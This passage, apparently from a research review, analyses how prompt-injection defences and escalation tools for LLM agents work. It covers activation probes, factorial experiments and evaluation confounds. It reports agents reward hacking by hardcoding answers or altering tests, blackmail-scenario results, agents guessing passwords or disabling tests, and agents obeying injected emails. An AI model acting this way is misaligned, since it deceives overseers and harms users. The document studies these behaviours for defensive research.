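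ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.86 and b = 0.87, the product is 0.748 and the square root is 0.252, so c can be anywhere from about 0.50 to 1.00. Each tool turned the vector by about 30 degrees, so the two results nearly coincide if both tools turned it in the same direction and are about 60 degrees apart if they turned it in opposite directions.

A similarity of 0.50 would be a large difference by Wetzler's standard. In another comparison on Llama-3-8B, the activations for a malicious instruction in JSON and the same instruction in plain text had a similarity below 0.5 in every layer, and Wetzler concluded that the format fundamentally changes how the model represents the input. The real similarity between the two tool runs is probably much closer to 1, since their prompts differed only in the name and description of one tool, but the published measurements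 do not confirm this.

The published numbers can't describe a single pair of vectors either. A cosine similarity of 0.86 implies a relative distance of at least √(1 − 0.86²), or 0.51, if the distance is divided by the length of either vector. Wetzler reports 0.48, so the figures are presumably averages over several inputs, layers or token positions, though Wetzler doesn't specify which. An average over 32 layers could hide a large difference in a few of them, including those where the model selects a tool.

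### Why a high similarity can hide a decisive change

Even a direct comparison between the two tools would have had a more basic problem, because cosine similarity gives weight to every component of a vector, while the model may base a particular choice on a single direction. The model computes a token's logit using a stored read-out vector, which *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes as the direction in the residual stream that promotes the token. A change along that direction affects the token's logit, whatever happens to the rest of the residual stream vector.

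For example, a residual-stream vector might have length 100 just before the model compares it with the read-out vectors. If a defence adds a shift of length 10 perpendicular to that vector, the new vector has length √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5, and its cosine similarity to the old one is 100/100.5, or about 0.995. If the read-out vector for the safe tool's first token has length 0.5 and points along the shift, the token's logit rises by 10 × 0.5 = 5, which multiplies its odds against any token with an unchanged logit by about 148. If the read-out vector were instead perpendicular to the shift, the logit would not change, but the cosine similarity would still be about 0.995.

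The relative distances in Wetzler's comparison are far larger than in this example. Each tool moved the activations by nearly half their length, so the shift could easily include a change along such a direction, or along one that encodes "this input is malicious".

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point and show that it matters in practice. They reworded questions from a logical reasoning test and found 27 cases in which the new wording made Qwen3-32B switch from the right answer to a wrong one. Shifting the output of one attention component towards its value under the original wording restored the right answer in 13 of these cases. Shifts of the same size in random directions restored it in none of 108 attempts.

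Wu and colleagues switched the model's tool calls with edits that each shifted its internal state along one direction. In the middle layers, these edits still worked after the researchers removed the part of the shift that directly raises the logit of the target tool's name. A single direction can therefore influence the choice of tool well before the last layer.

Cosine similarity can also be high for reasons unrelated to the input's meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four older models, including GPT-2 and BERT. In a late layer of XLNet, another of the four, the average similarity between random tokens from Wikipedia was 0.98, and one of the vector's 768 dimensions accounted for more than 99% of that similarity. When they set individual dimensions to zero, the dimensions that dominated the similarity were not the ones that most influenced the model's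 predictions.

Llama-3-8B has a comparable feature, which *House of Cards* (2024) describes as "massive activations", a few extremely large values that arise in an early feed-forward block and persist in the residual stream. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in another model, Qwen3-4B, the vector at a token with such a value points in almost the same direction whatever the input. If Wetzler's averages include such tokens, they would push both tools' scores towards 1. These tokens can't fully explain the scores, though, because comparing JSON with plain text gave values below 0.5 in the same model.

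The strongest reason to distrust the inference is the model's behaviour. If the same model made different calls with the safety-labelled tool than with the neutral tool, some of its activations must have differed before it wrote the first different token. The scores of 0.86 and 0.87 did not show this difference. A measure that can miss a change in how the model represents its choice can also miss a change in how it represents the situation, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

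### Whether the measurements describe the same model

That argument assumes that the activations and the behaviour came from the same model, which may not be true. Zenity Labs lists only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models for its main behavioural tests, not Llama-3-8B. Wetzler does not name the model used in the three-condition test. The published results do not show that Llama-3-8B ever calls the safety-labelled tool.

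This matters because prevention rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, which Wetzler lists as a limitation of the study. If the safety label doesn't change Llama-3-8B's behaviour, its activations should look similar with either tool, but that similarity would not be evidence about models whose behaviour does change. A better experiment would record the tool calls and the activations in the same runs.

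Wetzler also acknowledges that the study measured activations in only one model, tested a narrow range of attacks, and did not test attackers who knew about the safe tool and tried to avoid triggering it. Nor does the study identify which neurons or circuits produce the effect. According to the product announcement, real attacks may not resemble laboratory conditions.

The post contains one more internal measurement, which compares input formats rather than tools. Wetzler examined token probabilities from OpenAI's models on 15 malicious inputs and found that the JSON and plain-text versions of an input shared only about half of their five most likely next tokens. Wetzler took this as evidence that structured inputs "collapse" the range of likely continuations and so leave the model little room to refuse.

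Less than four weeks later, in *The Geometry of Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Wetzler withdrew that claim. The most likely tokens differed between the two formats, but the model assigned them about the same probability, so the range of continuations had not narrowed. Wetzler now attributed the success of structured attacks to the direction of the activations. In three open-source safety classifiers, which label prompts as safe or unsafe, steering the activations of structured attacks towards those of plain-language attacks restored detection. A classifier doesn't choose between tools, so this does not refute the explanation of the safe harbor tool, but it does remove one step from that explanation. It is also a case in which the direction of a change in representation determined the outcome.

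### What the safety label could be doing

The neutral-tool control leaves the question of how a name and a description can have so large an effect. Wetzler argues that models already prefer safe actions and use the label to identify the tool that satisfies that preference. This account explains why the neutral tool hardly helped, although it too would have let the model complete a structured call. The account fits less well with the 80% of attacks that failed when the agent had only dangerous tools. In those runs, the model evidently avoided the harmful call without a safe tool, so a lack of alternatives can explain at most the 20% that succeeded.

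The label could also act as a warning, so that after reading about a tool for unsafe content, the model represents the next suspicious input more strongly as malicious. The agent would again call the safe tool more often, but because of a change in what the model represents. The neutral tool does not control for this, because its description contains no such warning.

A third possibility is that the label makes the agent more cautious in general, and the false positive rate of about 20% gives this some support. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, partly because they include only whether each attack was prevented, not how often the agent called the safe tool, refused in text or continued with its proper task. The odds of a harmful call versus a task call are therefore unknown.

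It would help to add a fourth condition that puts the safe tool's wording in the system prompt, or in the description of an existing tool, but adds no new tool. If the wording alone prevented nearly 98.7% of attacks, the agent would not need the extra tool. If prevention stayed near 80%, the tool itself would be essential, and probes and patches could then test whether the model represents the attack differently when that tool is present.

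## Behavioural experiments that change the options or the instructions

Wetzler's experiment did not test the safety wording without the new tool. A design that fills this gap gives some agents only the tool, some only the wording, some both and some neither. It doesn't require access to a model's weights, so it also works on the commercial models that most companies use.

### A tool for reporting broken tests

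Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran an experiment of this kind on coding agents. It concerns reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without properly solving the problem, and not prompt injection. Each of the nine programming problems came with a faulty test. Some tests accepted only one of several correct answers, so an agent could solve the problem and still fail. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or changed the test files.

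Gomez used a 2×2 factorial design to vary whether agents had an escalation tool, which sends a written report to a human reviewer, and whether they had a policy document that prohibits changing tests and hardcoding outputs. Eight models from five companies attempted every problem five times under each of the four combinations, giving 360 runs for each.

| Share of runs with reward hacking | No policy | Policy |
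|---|---|---|
| No escalation tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Escalation tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

In a fifth condition, the agents had only a brief instruction in the system prompt not to reward-hack, without the tool or the document. The rate was 16.9%.

A factorial design also shows whether the effect of one element depends on the other. The tool lowered the hacking rate by 8.6 percentage points without the policy and by 4.4 points with it, but there was less hacking left to prevent with the policy, so odds allow a fairer comparison. In Gomez's statistical model, the tool alone divides the odds of hacking by 2.14 and the policy alone divides them by 4.10. If the two effects were independent, the combination would divide the odds by 2.14 × 4.10, or 8.8, and the model's estimate is 9.2. The results are therefore about what one would expect if neither effect depended on the other, although Gomez stresses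 the value of pairing the two.

Independent checks found a correct solution in 50.6% of runs with neither element and 52.5% of runs with both, so the agents did not avoid hacking by giving up.

The averages hide large differences between models. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never hacked, and two Gemini models accounted for all 19 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with the tool alone (28.9%) or the policy alone (31.1%) than with neither (24.4%), although each figure comes from only 45 runs. Baseline hacking rates also varied by problem, from 2.5% to 77.5%. In a more cautious analysis that accounts for the similarity of runs on the same problem, the combination reduced the odds of hacking by a factor of 5.6 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.6).

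### Did the tool work as an extra option?

If the tool's only effect were to add an option, it would reduce all the other outcomes by the same factor. The two types of hacking fit this prediction. With neither the tool nor the policy, agents hardcoded answers in 50 runs and tampered with tests in 35, a ratio of 1.43. With the tool alone, the counts were 32 and 22, a ratio of 1.45. The policy changed the mix to 12 and 23, mainly by preventing hardcoding.

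The split between hacking and other behaviour fits less well. Agents with the tool alone called it in 59 runs, leaving 301. If those calls had come evenly from all types of run, about 71 of the remaining runs would have involved hacking, but only 52 did. The tool or its wording may have made hacking less attractive, or agents may have escalated mostly on the problems where they would otherwise have hacked. Gomez notes that one problem had both the most hacking and the most escalation, which favours the second explanation.

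Agents with the tool were also advised to use it, both in the prompt, which described escalating as "always preferable to gaming the tests", and in the tool's description. As Gomez acknowledges, the experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the tool's availability from that of the advice. It also had no neutral tool like Wetzler's. The instructions for conflicts between the policy and the task differed too. Agents with only the policy were told not to complete the task, while agents with both the policy and the tool were told to escalate. This may partly explain why use of the tool rose from 16.4% of runs without the policy to 26.4% with it.

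Gomez reports a much larger effect from a 2025 experiment. Across ten models in a scenario where the agent could resort to blackmail, an escalation channel reduced the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. That experiment did not separate the effect of the channel from that of a policy, so the later experiment is more informative about the cause, despite its smaller effect.

### Agents that notice a problem but do not report it

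In 797 of the 1,800 runs across all five conditions, the coding agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments, and in 684 of those they correctly identified the defect. They mentioned a concern in the submitted solution in only 213 runs, although nothing prevented them from doing so.

The tool doesn't seem to have made agents better at noticing the defect. In the two conditions that included the tool, agents correctly identified the defect in their visible reasoning in 38.2% of runs. Gomez gives no matching figure for the other three conditions, but the totals imply about 37.9%, if both counts include only correct diagnoses.

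Gomez describes the effect as redirection because 98.7% of the 154 escalations involved no hacking. That figure alone is weak evidence, since an agent that escalated might not have hacked even without the option to escalate. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence. The tool alone reduced hacks by 31, from 85 to 54, while agents escalated in 59 runs. Some agents therefore probably reported a defect instead of exploiting it, but many of the reports must have come from runs in which the agent would not have hacked anyway.

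Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured the timing of this process more closely. They gave coding agents repair tasks and broke the environment so that the agents could not continue without outside help, for example by making the source files read-only. For each fault, they defined in advance which observations would show that the agent was stuck. With read-only source files, the agent had to see its edit fail and then either find that another user owned the files or fail to change their permissions. Each of eight models attempted the same tasks with and without a tool called `escalate_to_human`.

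| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average number of calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that exhausted the 80-step budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that step | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling tests, and all of them came after the agent had enough evidence. The tool changed what the agents did after gathering evidence, but not the gathering itself.

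The escalation tool hardly helped some models. Kimi K2.5 made 45.0 fewer calls after the evidence was available, but Qwen3-Coder 480B made only 4.2 fewer and Qwen3-Coder 30B only 0.9 fewer. The 30B model used the tool in 19.7% of these runs. The two Qwen models had less to gain because they almost never exhausted the budget without the tool. They usually ended the run by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. Every model could do this from the start, so they already had an honest way to end the run without the escalation tool. The tool also came with instructions to use it for persistent faults, so this study has the same confound as Gomez's.

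A reminder worked better for Qwen3-Coder 30B. In a separate test on new tasks, the researchers added a monitor that, on detecting signs of a persistent fault, restated the evidence and suggested reviewing what work was still possible. Escalations rose from 16.3% of runs to 42.5%. All the evidence was already in the model's context. The rise could mean that the reminder led the model to recognise for the first time that it was stuck, or that it gave more weight to something the model already represented.

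The point of sufficient evidence has a similar limitation. It marks when a reader could conclude from the text that the agent needs help, not when the model reaches that conclusion. If the tool made the model recognise the fault ten steps earlier, the average of 7.5 steps would not change.

### Offering an exit without recommending it

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to add an option without adding advice. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful questions with four harmful answers and asked them to choose one and explain why. They then added a fifth answer, "I refuse to answer". The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response.

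| Model | Four harmful answers | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Llama chose the fifth answer, refusal, in only 2.0% of cases. In another 33.3%, it refused in its own words, which any of the models could have done without that option. Presenting refusal as a valid answer was evidently enough to make the other three models choose it much more often.

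This still doesn't prove an action-level explanation. Seeing "I refuse to answer" on the list may suggest to the model that it should refuse the question. A safety instruction in the system prompt, without the extra answer, again lowered GPT-4o's rate from 34.3% to 1.3%. Because the new option and the new instruction had exactly the same effect on the score, we can't tell from the score how either one worked.

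Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, compared telling tool-using agents that they could quit with telling them when to quit. They used 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions were harmless but left out something important. One prompt told the agent only that it could quit at any time. Another required it to quit when, for instance, it could not rule out negative consequences. Across 12 models, the first prompt raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The second raised it by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03.

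In an example from the study, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent that knows only that it can quit says this is ambiguous and sends the money to the first address anyway. The agent with the stricter prompt stops and asks which address to use. Both agents recognise the ambiguity, but only the stricter prompt leads the agent to act on it.

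An option can also affect an agent that does not use it. Qwen3-8B's safety score rose by 0.33 when the prompt mentioned quitting, but the model quit in only 4 of 144 tasks (2.8%). Moving all four from the worst score to the best would have raised the average by only 0.08. The rest of the gain must come from tasks where the model did not quit, perhaps because the sentence about quitting made it more careful, or from chance variation between runs.

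Instructions can change which action an agent chooses even when the available actions stay the same. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents software tasks that they could not complete without changing a protected test. Claude Fable 5.1 could always choose from the same seven actions, including stopping and escalating to a human. It escalated in every run under one set of instructions, but in none of seven runs under another set that told it to stop if it found a flawed test. It never changed the protected test under either set, so a score based only on violations would have shown no difference. The samples are small, but the change from every run to none is hard to attribute to chance.

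Descriptions of the options can also matter. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) offered agents six tools for each task. All six could complete it, but three had more power than necessary, such as direct access to a whole database. The researchers tested labels showing how much power each tool had and an instruction to use as little power as possible, separately and together. Qwen3.5-397B used an overly powerful tool in 77.2% of tasks with neither, 73.0% with the labels, 53.5% with the instruction and 39.3% with both.

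The labels and the instruction seem to depend on each other here, unlike the two elements in Gomez's experiment. The labels lowered the rate by 4.2 points without the instruction and by 14.2 points with it. Plausibly, the instruction tells the model what kind of tool to prefer, and the labels show which tools qualify. Labels in the same format that gave only response times did not reduce the use of powerful tools, so the effect depends on the content of the labels and not just on the extra text.

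### Fewer successful attacks because the agent stopped acting

A common defence surrounds the user's task with a warning about injected instructions. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found that much of this defence's apparent success came from agents being inactive.

The effect was largest in Mistral-Nemo-12B, an open-weight model. It called at least one tool in 94.6% of test cases without the warning and in 40.8% with it. When it called no tool under the warning, it wrote out a plan instead of acting. The warning appeared to prevent 110 attacks, but in 76 of those cases the agent made no tool call.

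The overall success rate is the share of cases in which the agent acts, multiplied by the attack success rate in those cases:

Without the warning: 0.946 × 32.8% = 31.0%

With the warning: 0.408 × 11.9% = 4.9%

If the warning had changed only how often the agent acted, the attack success rate would have been 0.408 × 32.8%, or 13.4%. By this calculation, inactivity explains 17.6 of the 26.1 points by which the rate fell, and the lower attack success rate among cases where the agent acted explains the other 8.5. Even those 8.5 points may not reflect better resistance, because the cases in which the defended agent still acts may differ from the rest. For example, their attack text may be less persuasive. It would be fairer to compare only the cases in which the agent acts both with and without the warning.

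Another defence, putting delimiters around the user's task, appeared to help only by making the model act less often. Qwen3.5-9B acted in 44.2% of cases with the delimiters and 80.8% without them. When it did act, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the delimiters (26.0% compared with 24.5%).

Evaluators should therefore report benign utility, how often the agent acts, and how often attacks succeed when it does. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), two defences of GPT-4o had similar attack success rates: 7.9% for a classifier that looks for injections and 6.5% for a tool filter. But the agent completed only 42.1% of harmless tasks with the classifier, compared with 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% with no defence. Benign utility is not always enough to show that an agent has stopped acting. Mistral-Nemo-12B stopped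 acting when given the warning, but it completed 2.3% of its tasks both with and without it.

An agent can also appear more cautious because it is failing at its tasks. Parkinson and colleagues found that labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's use of powerful tools from 12.9% of tasks to 3.9%. But the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it began calling tools that did not exist.

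Some runs produce a score without testing the agent. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting error, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such failures. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a test suite that counted 43 attack messages as attacks, although 39 of them never reached the agent.

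Experiments that add a tool should also control for the order of the tool list, because the new tool may shift the positions of the others. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 29.5% of cases when the attacker's tool came last and in 48.2% when it came first. Bounite and Iklassov suggest drawing a random order for each case, using the same orders with and without the defence, and averaging over several draws. An experimenter should also repeat some runs with nothing changed. When Bounite and Iklassov did this with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 13.8% of the verdicts changed, so a small difference between two single runs may mean little.

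### What an agent writes and what it represents

With these checks in place, a behavioural experiment can show that a tool or an instruction caused the agent to act differently. It can also compare what the agent expresses about its situation before and after the change. The coding agents identified faulty tests about equally often with and without an escalation tool, and collected evidence of a fault equally quickly. An action-level explanation predicts this result, since the agents seem to have had the same information but acted on it differently.

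However, an agent may state one fact and act on another. Gomez measured whether agents noticed that a test was faulty, not whether they represented hardcoding an answer as cheating. The policy or the wording of the tool could have strengthened the representation of hardcoding as cheating without affecting whether agents noticed the fault. An agent might write "this test is wrong" in both conditions but represent hardcoding as acceptable in one and as a violation in the other.

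Asking the agent whether it regards the shortcut as cheating might cause it to make that judgement, as with Wetzler's safety labels. Reading the agent's visible reasoning avoids this problem, but that reasoning is incomplete. Zhang points out that it can show that a model has noticed a conflict but cannot establish the model's hidden goals, and that companies expose different amounts of this reasoning. Gomez also monitored only visible reasoning and code comments, and notes that developers with access to a model's activations might detect more.

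## Probing what the agent represents

Researchers who have a model's weights can use probes to look for information that the agent never writes down. A defence that changes how the mail assistant represents the stranger's email should change how well a suitable probe separates attacked from harmless runs, while one that changes only which action the assistant chooses should not. This comparison is easy to misread, mainly because the probe may have learned a different property from the one its designer intended.

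### Training a linear probe

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read an injected instruction. They collected AgentDojo runs from eight open-weight models. At each turn, they recorded the residual-stream vector h at the end of the prompt, just before the model began its reply, and they did so separately for every layer. They labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, whatever the agent did next. The probe turns each vector into a score z and a probability p:

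z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each component of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until p is close to 1 on positive turns and close to 0 on negative ones.

The probe then has to work on cases it was not trained on. Dong and colleagues combined four system prompts, four sets of tasks and six attack templates into 92 valid settings. They trained on eight of these and tested on 16 whose system prompt, tasks and template were all new.

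The reported result is an AUROC. It pairs every positive case with every negative one and gives the share of pairs in which the positive case scores higher. Suppose three attacked runs score 3, 2 and 0.5, and three harmless runs score 1, 0 and −1. The attacked run scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The best probes for the eight models reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. The probe scores are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues chose each model's layer by its score on the test set. The chosen layer ranged from the 2nd of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to the 92nd of 93 in Kimi-K3. Scores also depended on token position. In Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC was 0.976 just before the reply and 0.794 just after the tool call. A study that compares two conditions should therefore fix the layer and position in advance.

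### Applying the probe to defended runs

To test a defence, the researcher trains the probe on undefended runs, freezes w and b, and applies the probe to the same tasks and attacks with the defence switched on. The main comparison is between the probe's AUROC with and without the defence.

A frozen probe can start to misclassify runs even when no information is lost. In the example above, a threshold of 0 catches all three attacks. If the defence lowers every score by 2, the same threshold catches only one, but the AUROC stays at 0.89 because the order of the scores is unchanged. If the defence instead lowers only the attacked runs' scores by 2, the AUROC falls to 0.44, and the probe no longer separates the two groups.

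*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for an attack instead of a defence. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, after which the models almost never refused harmful requests. Probes trained on the original models to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts still had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995 after fine-tuning, across 72 measurements. But with the original threshold, they classified at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts gave accuracies between 45% and 97%, so it does not always fix the problem.

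A frozen probe tests whether the old direction still carries the information, while a probe refitted on the defended runs tests whether any direction does. Refitting can hide a difference that the frozen probe detects. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a study of attacks that split prompts into unusual tokens, two differently trained versions of a model scored 0.968 and 0.698 with a frozen probe but 1.000 and 0.952 with refitted ones.

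Refitting probes can also create a difference. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from conversations with allies. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match in those conversations, so a probe could learn to read either. They are opposites in conversations with rivals. Across 14 versions of the system prompt, AUROCs on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for a single frozen probe. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had been perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

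An AUROC of 0.080 also means the information is still present, because reversing the scores would give 0.920. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, a probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on a model that always lied to rivals, while probes trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000.

The same ambiguity could mislead a study of defences. If the undefended mail assistant calls `forward_email` in every attacked run and in no harmless one, a probe trained on these runs may detect either the attack or the upcoming call. If it detects the call, a safe tool that changed only the call would appear to change how the model represents the email. To separate the two, the training data should include attacks that the agent ignored and harmless runs in which the user asked it to forward something.

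### How much data "no difference" requires

A small study can easily miss a real change in the probe's performance. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, for example 0.03 in AUROC. The data support "no difference" only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin.

With 100 attacked and 100 harmless runs in each condition and an AUROC of about 0.90, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06 for the difference in AUROC between conditions, which is too wide for a margin of 0.03. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the interval shrinks to about ±0.02. Using the same tasks in both conditions can narrow it further, but repeated runs of one task add less information than independent runs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for one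 probe, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.95 calculated by resampling whole tasks.

AUROC is also insensitive near its maximum. If two groups of scores are normally distributed and the gap between their means shrinks from six standard deviations to four, the AUROC falls only from 1.000 to 0.998. A study should therefore also report the gap between the scores for attacked and harmless cases.

### Checking what the probe has learned

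A simple control is to shuffle the labels between runs and retrain the probe. The AUROC on held-out data should fall to about 0.5. If it stays higher, information has probably leaked from the training set into the test set, perhaps because turns from the same run appear in both.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a stricter control, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that a probe can learn only by memorising words. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy at identifying parts of speech minus its accuracy on this control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech was therefore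 weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, because the network could also learn most of the random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that such baselines are needed but objects that this control task rewards pure memorisation and does not look much like natural language. However, memorisation is a real danger in agent studies. Kale and Vishwanath point out that AgentDojo's attackers reuse the same bank account or email address within an application, so a probe could learn to recognise that account or address.

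Another control is a baseline that uses only surface features. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts could distinguish their harmful prompts from their harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.84. Models without safety training also distinguished them almost as well as their safety-trained versions did (0.907–0.944 versus 0.946–0.976). A probe for "harmful" may therefore detect something as simple as the prompt's topic.

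Testing a probe on attack families absent from its training data shows whether it has learned more than one template. Such testing cannot reveal a shortcut that works in both the training and test data, and the usual tests of injection probes contain such a shortcut.

### Probes that learn the conversation

Kale and Vishwanath tested six open-weight models on AgentDojo and trained their standard probe with Dong and colleagues' procedure. In the standard evaluation, the positive cases are turns where the agent has just read an injection, and the negative cases are other turns from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in when the turns occur and how much text the agent has just read.

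To measure how much this helps, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier without activations, using only four numbers that describe the position in the conversation and three text lengths. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes.

They then paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes, which kept the attack's formatting but replaced its request with harmless text, such as a notice that a meeting had moved. A probe that detects injections should flag neither. Finally, they added clean twins, look-alikes and attacks stripped of their formatting to the probes' training data. The table gives medians over the six models, for applications included in that training data.

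| | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Unformatted attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| Improved classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| Improved classifier, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 96% |

The standard probes detected the injections to some extent, since they usually scored an attack above its twin. But they also flagged most harmless moments at the same point in a conversation. The bottom two rows use the same classifier, so the fall from 59% to 17% comes from the training data alone.

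In new applications, the improved probe flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but it also flagged fewer unformatted attacks than the standard probe (58% compared with 95%). Its scores had dropped overall, so the old threshold was too high. It was still better than the standard probe at ranking unformatted attacks above their twins (0.85 compared with 0.78).

Defences change the features that the standard probes had learned. A reminder after every tool result makes the text longer, a filter that deletes suspicious passages makes it shorter, and a safe tool may end the run early. Any of these could shift a probe's scores without changing how the model represents the email. A fair test of a defence therefore needs clean twins for both the runs with the defence and the runs without it.

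Even a probe that passes this test may detect little more than the words in the text. A classifier trained on the matched data, using counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool result, distinguished attacks from their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99. Probes had a clearer advantage on unformatted attacks in new applications, where the improved probe scored 0.85 and the word-count classifier 0.78.

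### Exposure to an attack that succeeds

Dong and colleagues concluded that models encode their exposure to an injection even when they go on to obey it. In one test, another language model rewrote injections until they worked, and the researchers kept 500 successful attacks on each of two models. Probes trained on the original attacks reached AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on these runs. But the negative cases were again other turns of the same runs, so position and length could have helped the probes distinguish them.

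Kale and Vishwanath's data largely answer this objection. In new applications, the improved probes still scored 0.96 to 1.00 when comparing only the attacks that agents fell for with their clean twins. They scored 0.81 to 0.98 on attacks that the agents ignored. Successful attacks may change the agent's representations more, or the probes may partly detect which action the agent is about to choose.

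Agents' written reasoning under attack also suggests that they can notice an injection without resisting it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify Qwen3-8B's reasoning and actions at 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection. The reasoning mentioned no risk in 30.9% of these turns. In 47.0%, the agent recognised the risk but did not defend against it successfully. It both recognised the risk and acted safely in only 22.1%.

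The researchers turned the probe into a defence called AGRI. When the probe's probability exceeds 0.5, the software inserts a short first-person passage at the start of the model's reasoning. The passage warns that the tool result may contain an injected task and commits the model to the user's original request. It remains active for three more turns.

| | Qwen3-8B attack success | Qwen3-8B benign utility | Qwen3.5-27B attack success | Qwen3.5-27B benign utility |
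|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.2% | 65.6% | 34.6% | 92.4% |
| Reminder after every tool result | 18.2% | 68.0% | 0.1% | 89.0% |
| Passage at every turn | 3.6% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 82.4% |
| Passage when the probe detects an injection | 2.9% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 89.7% |

The passage stopped almost as many attacks without the probe, so the probe mainly helped to avoid disrupting harmless tasks. Dong and colleagues believe that the passage connects an existing signal to the agent's actions, which would be a change in coupling. But the passage also includes a warning that the model may have read an injection, and this warning could strengthen the representation itself. Comparing a frozen probe's scores before and after the passage would help distinguish these explanations.

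The passage sometimes failed even when the model repeated its content. In one case, the model wrote out the user's original request for a restaurant recommendation and found the right restaurant, but then sent the email the attacker had asked for.

### Needing a tool and calling one

A similar gap appears in ordinary tool use. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They gave four models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a problem or question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' need for the tool did not match their use of it in 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual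 questions.

Both properties were often readable, although need was harder to read for factual questions. In the late layers at the last prompt token, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. In most mismatches, the need probe was right but the model's action did not follow, which Cheng and colleagues call a knowing-doing gap.

These results are weaker evidence of such a gap than they seem. According to the published counts, the correlation between needing the calculator and calling it was only 0.22 in Qwen3-8B, so probes for the two would tend to point in different directions anyway. The researchers also trained the need probe to match the true need as closely as possible, so most of the mismatch falls between the probe and the action. On arithmetic, the probe may detect how long or complicated the expression is rather than the model's assessment of its own ability.

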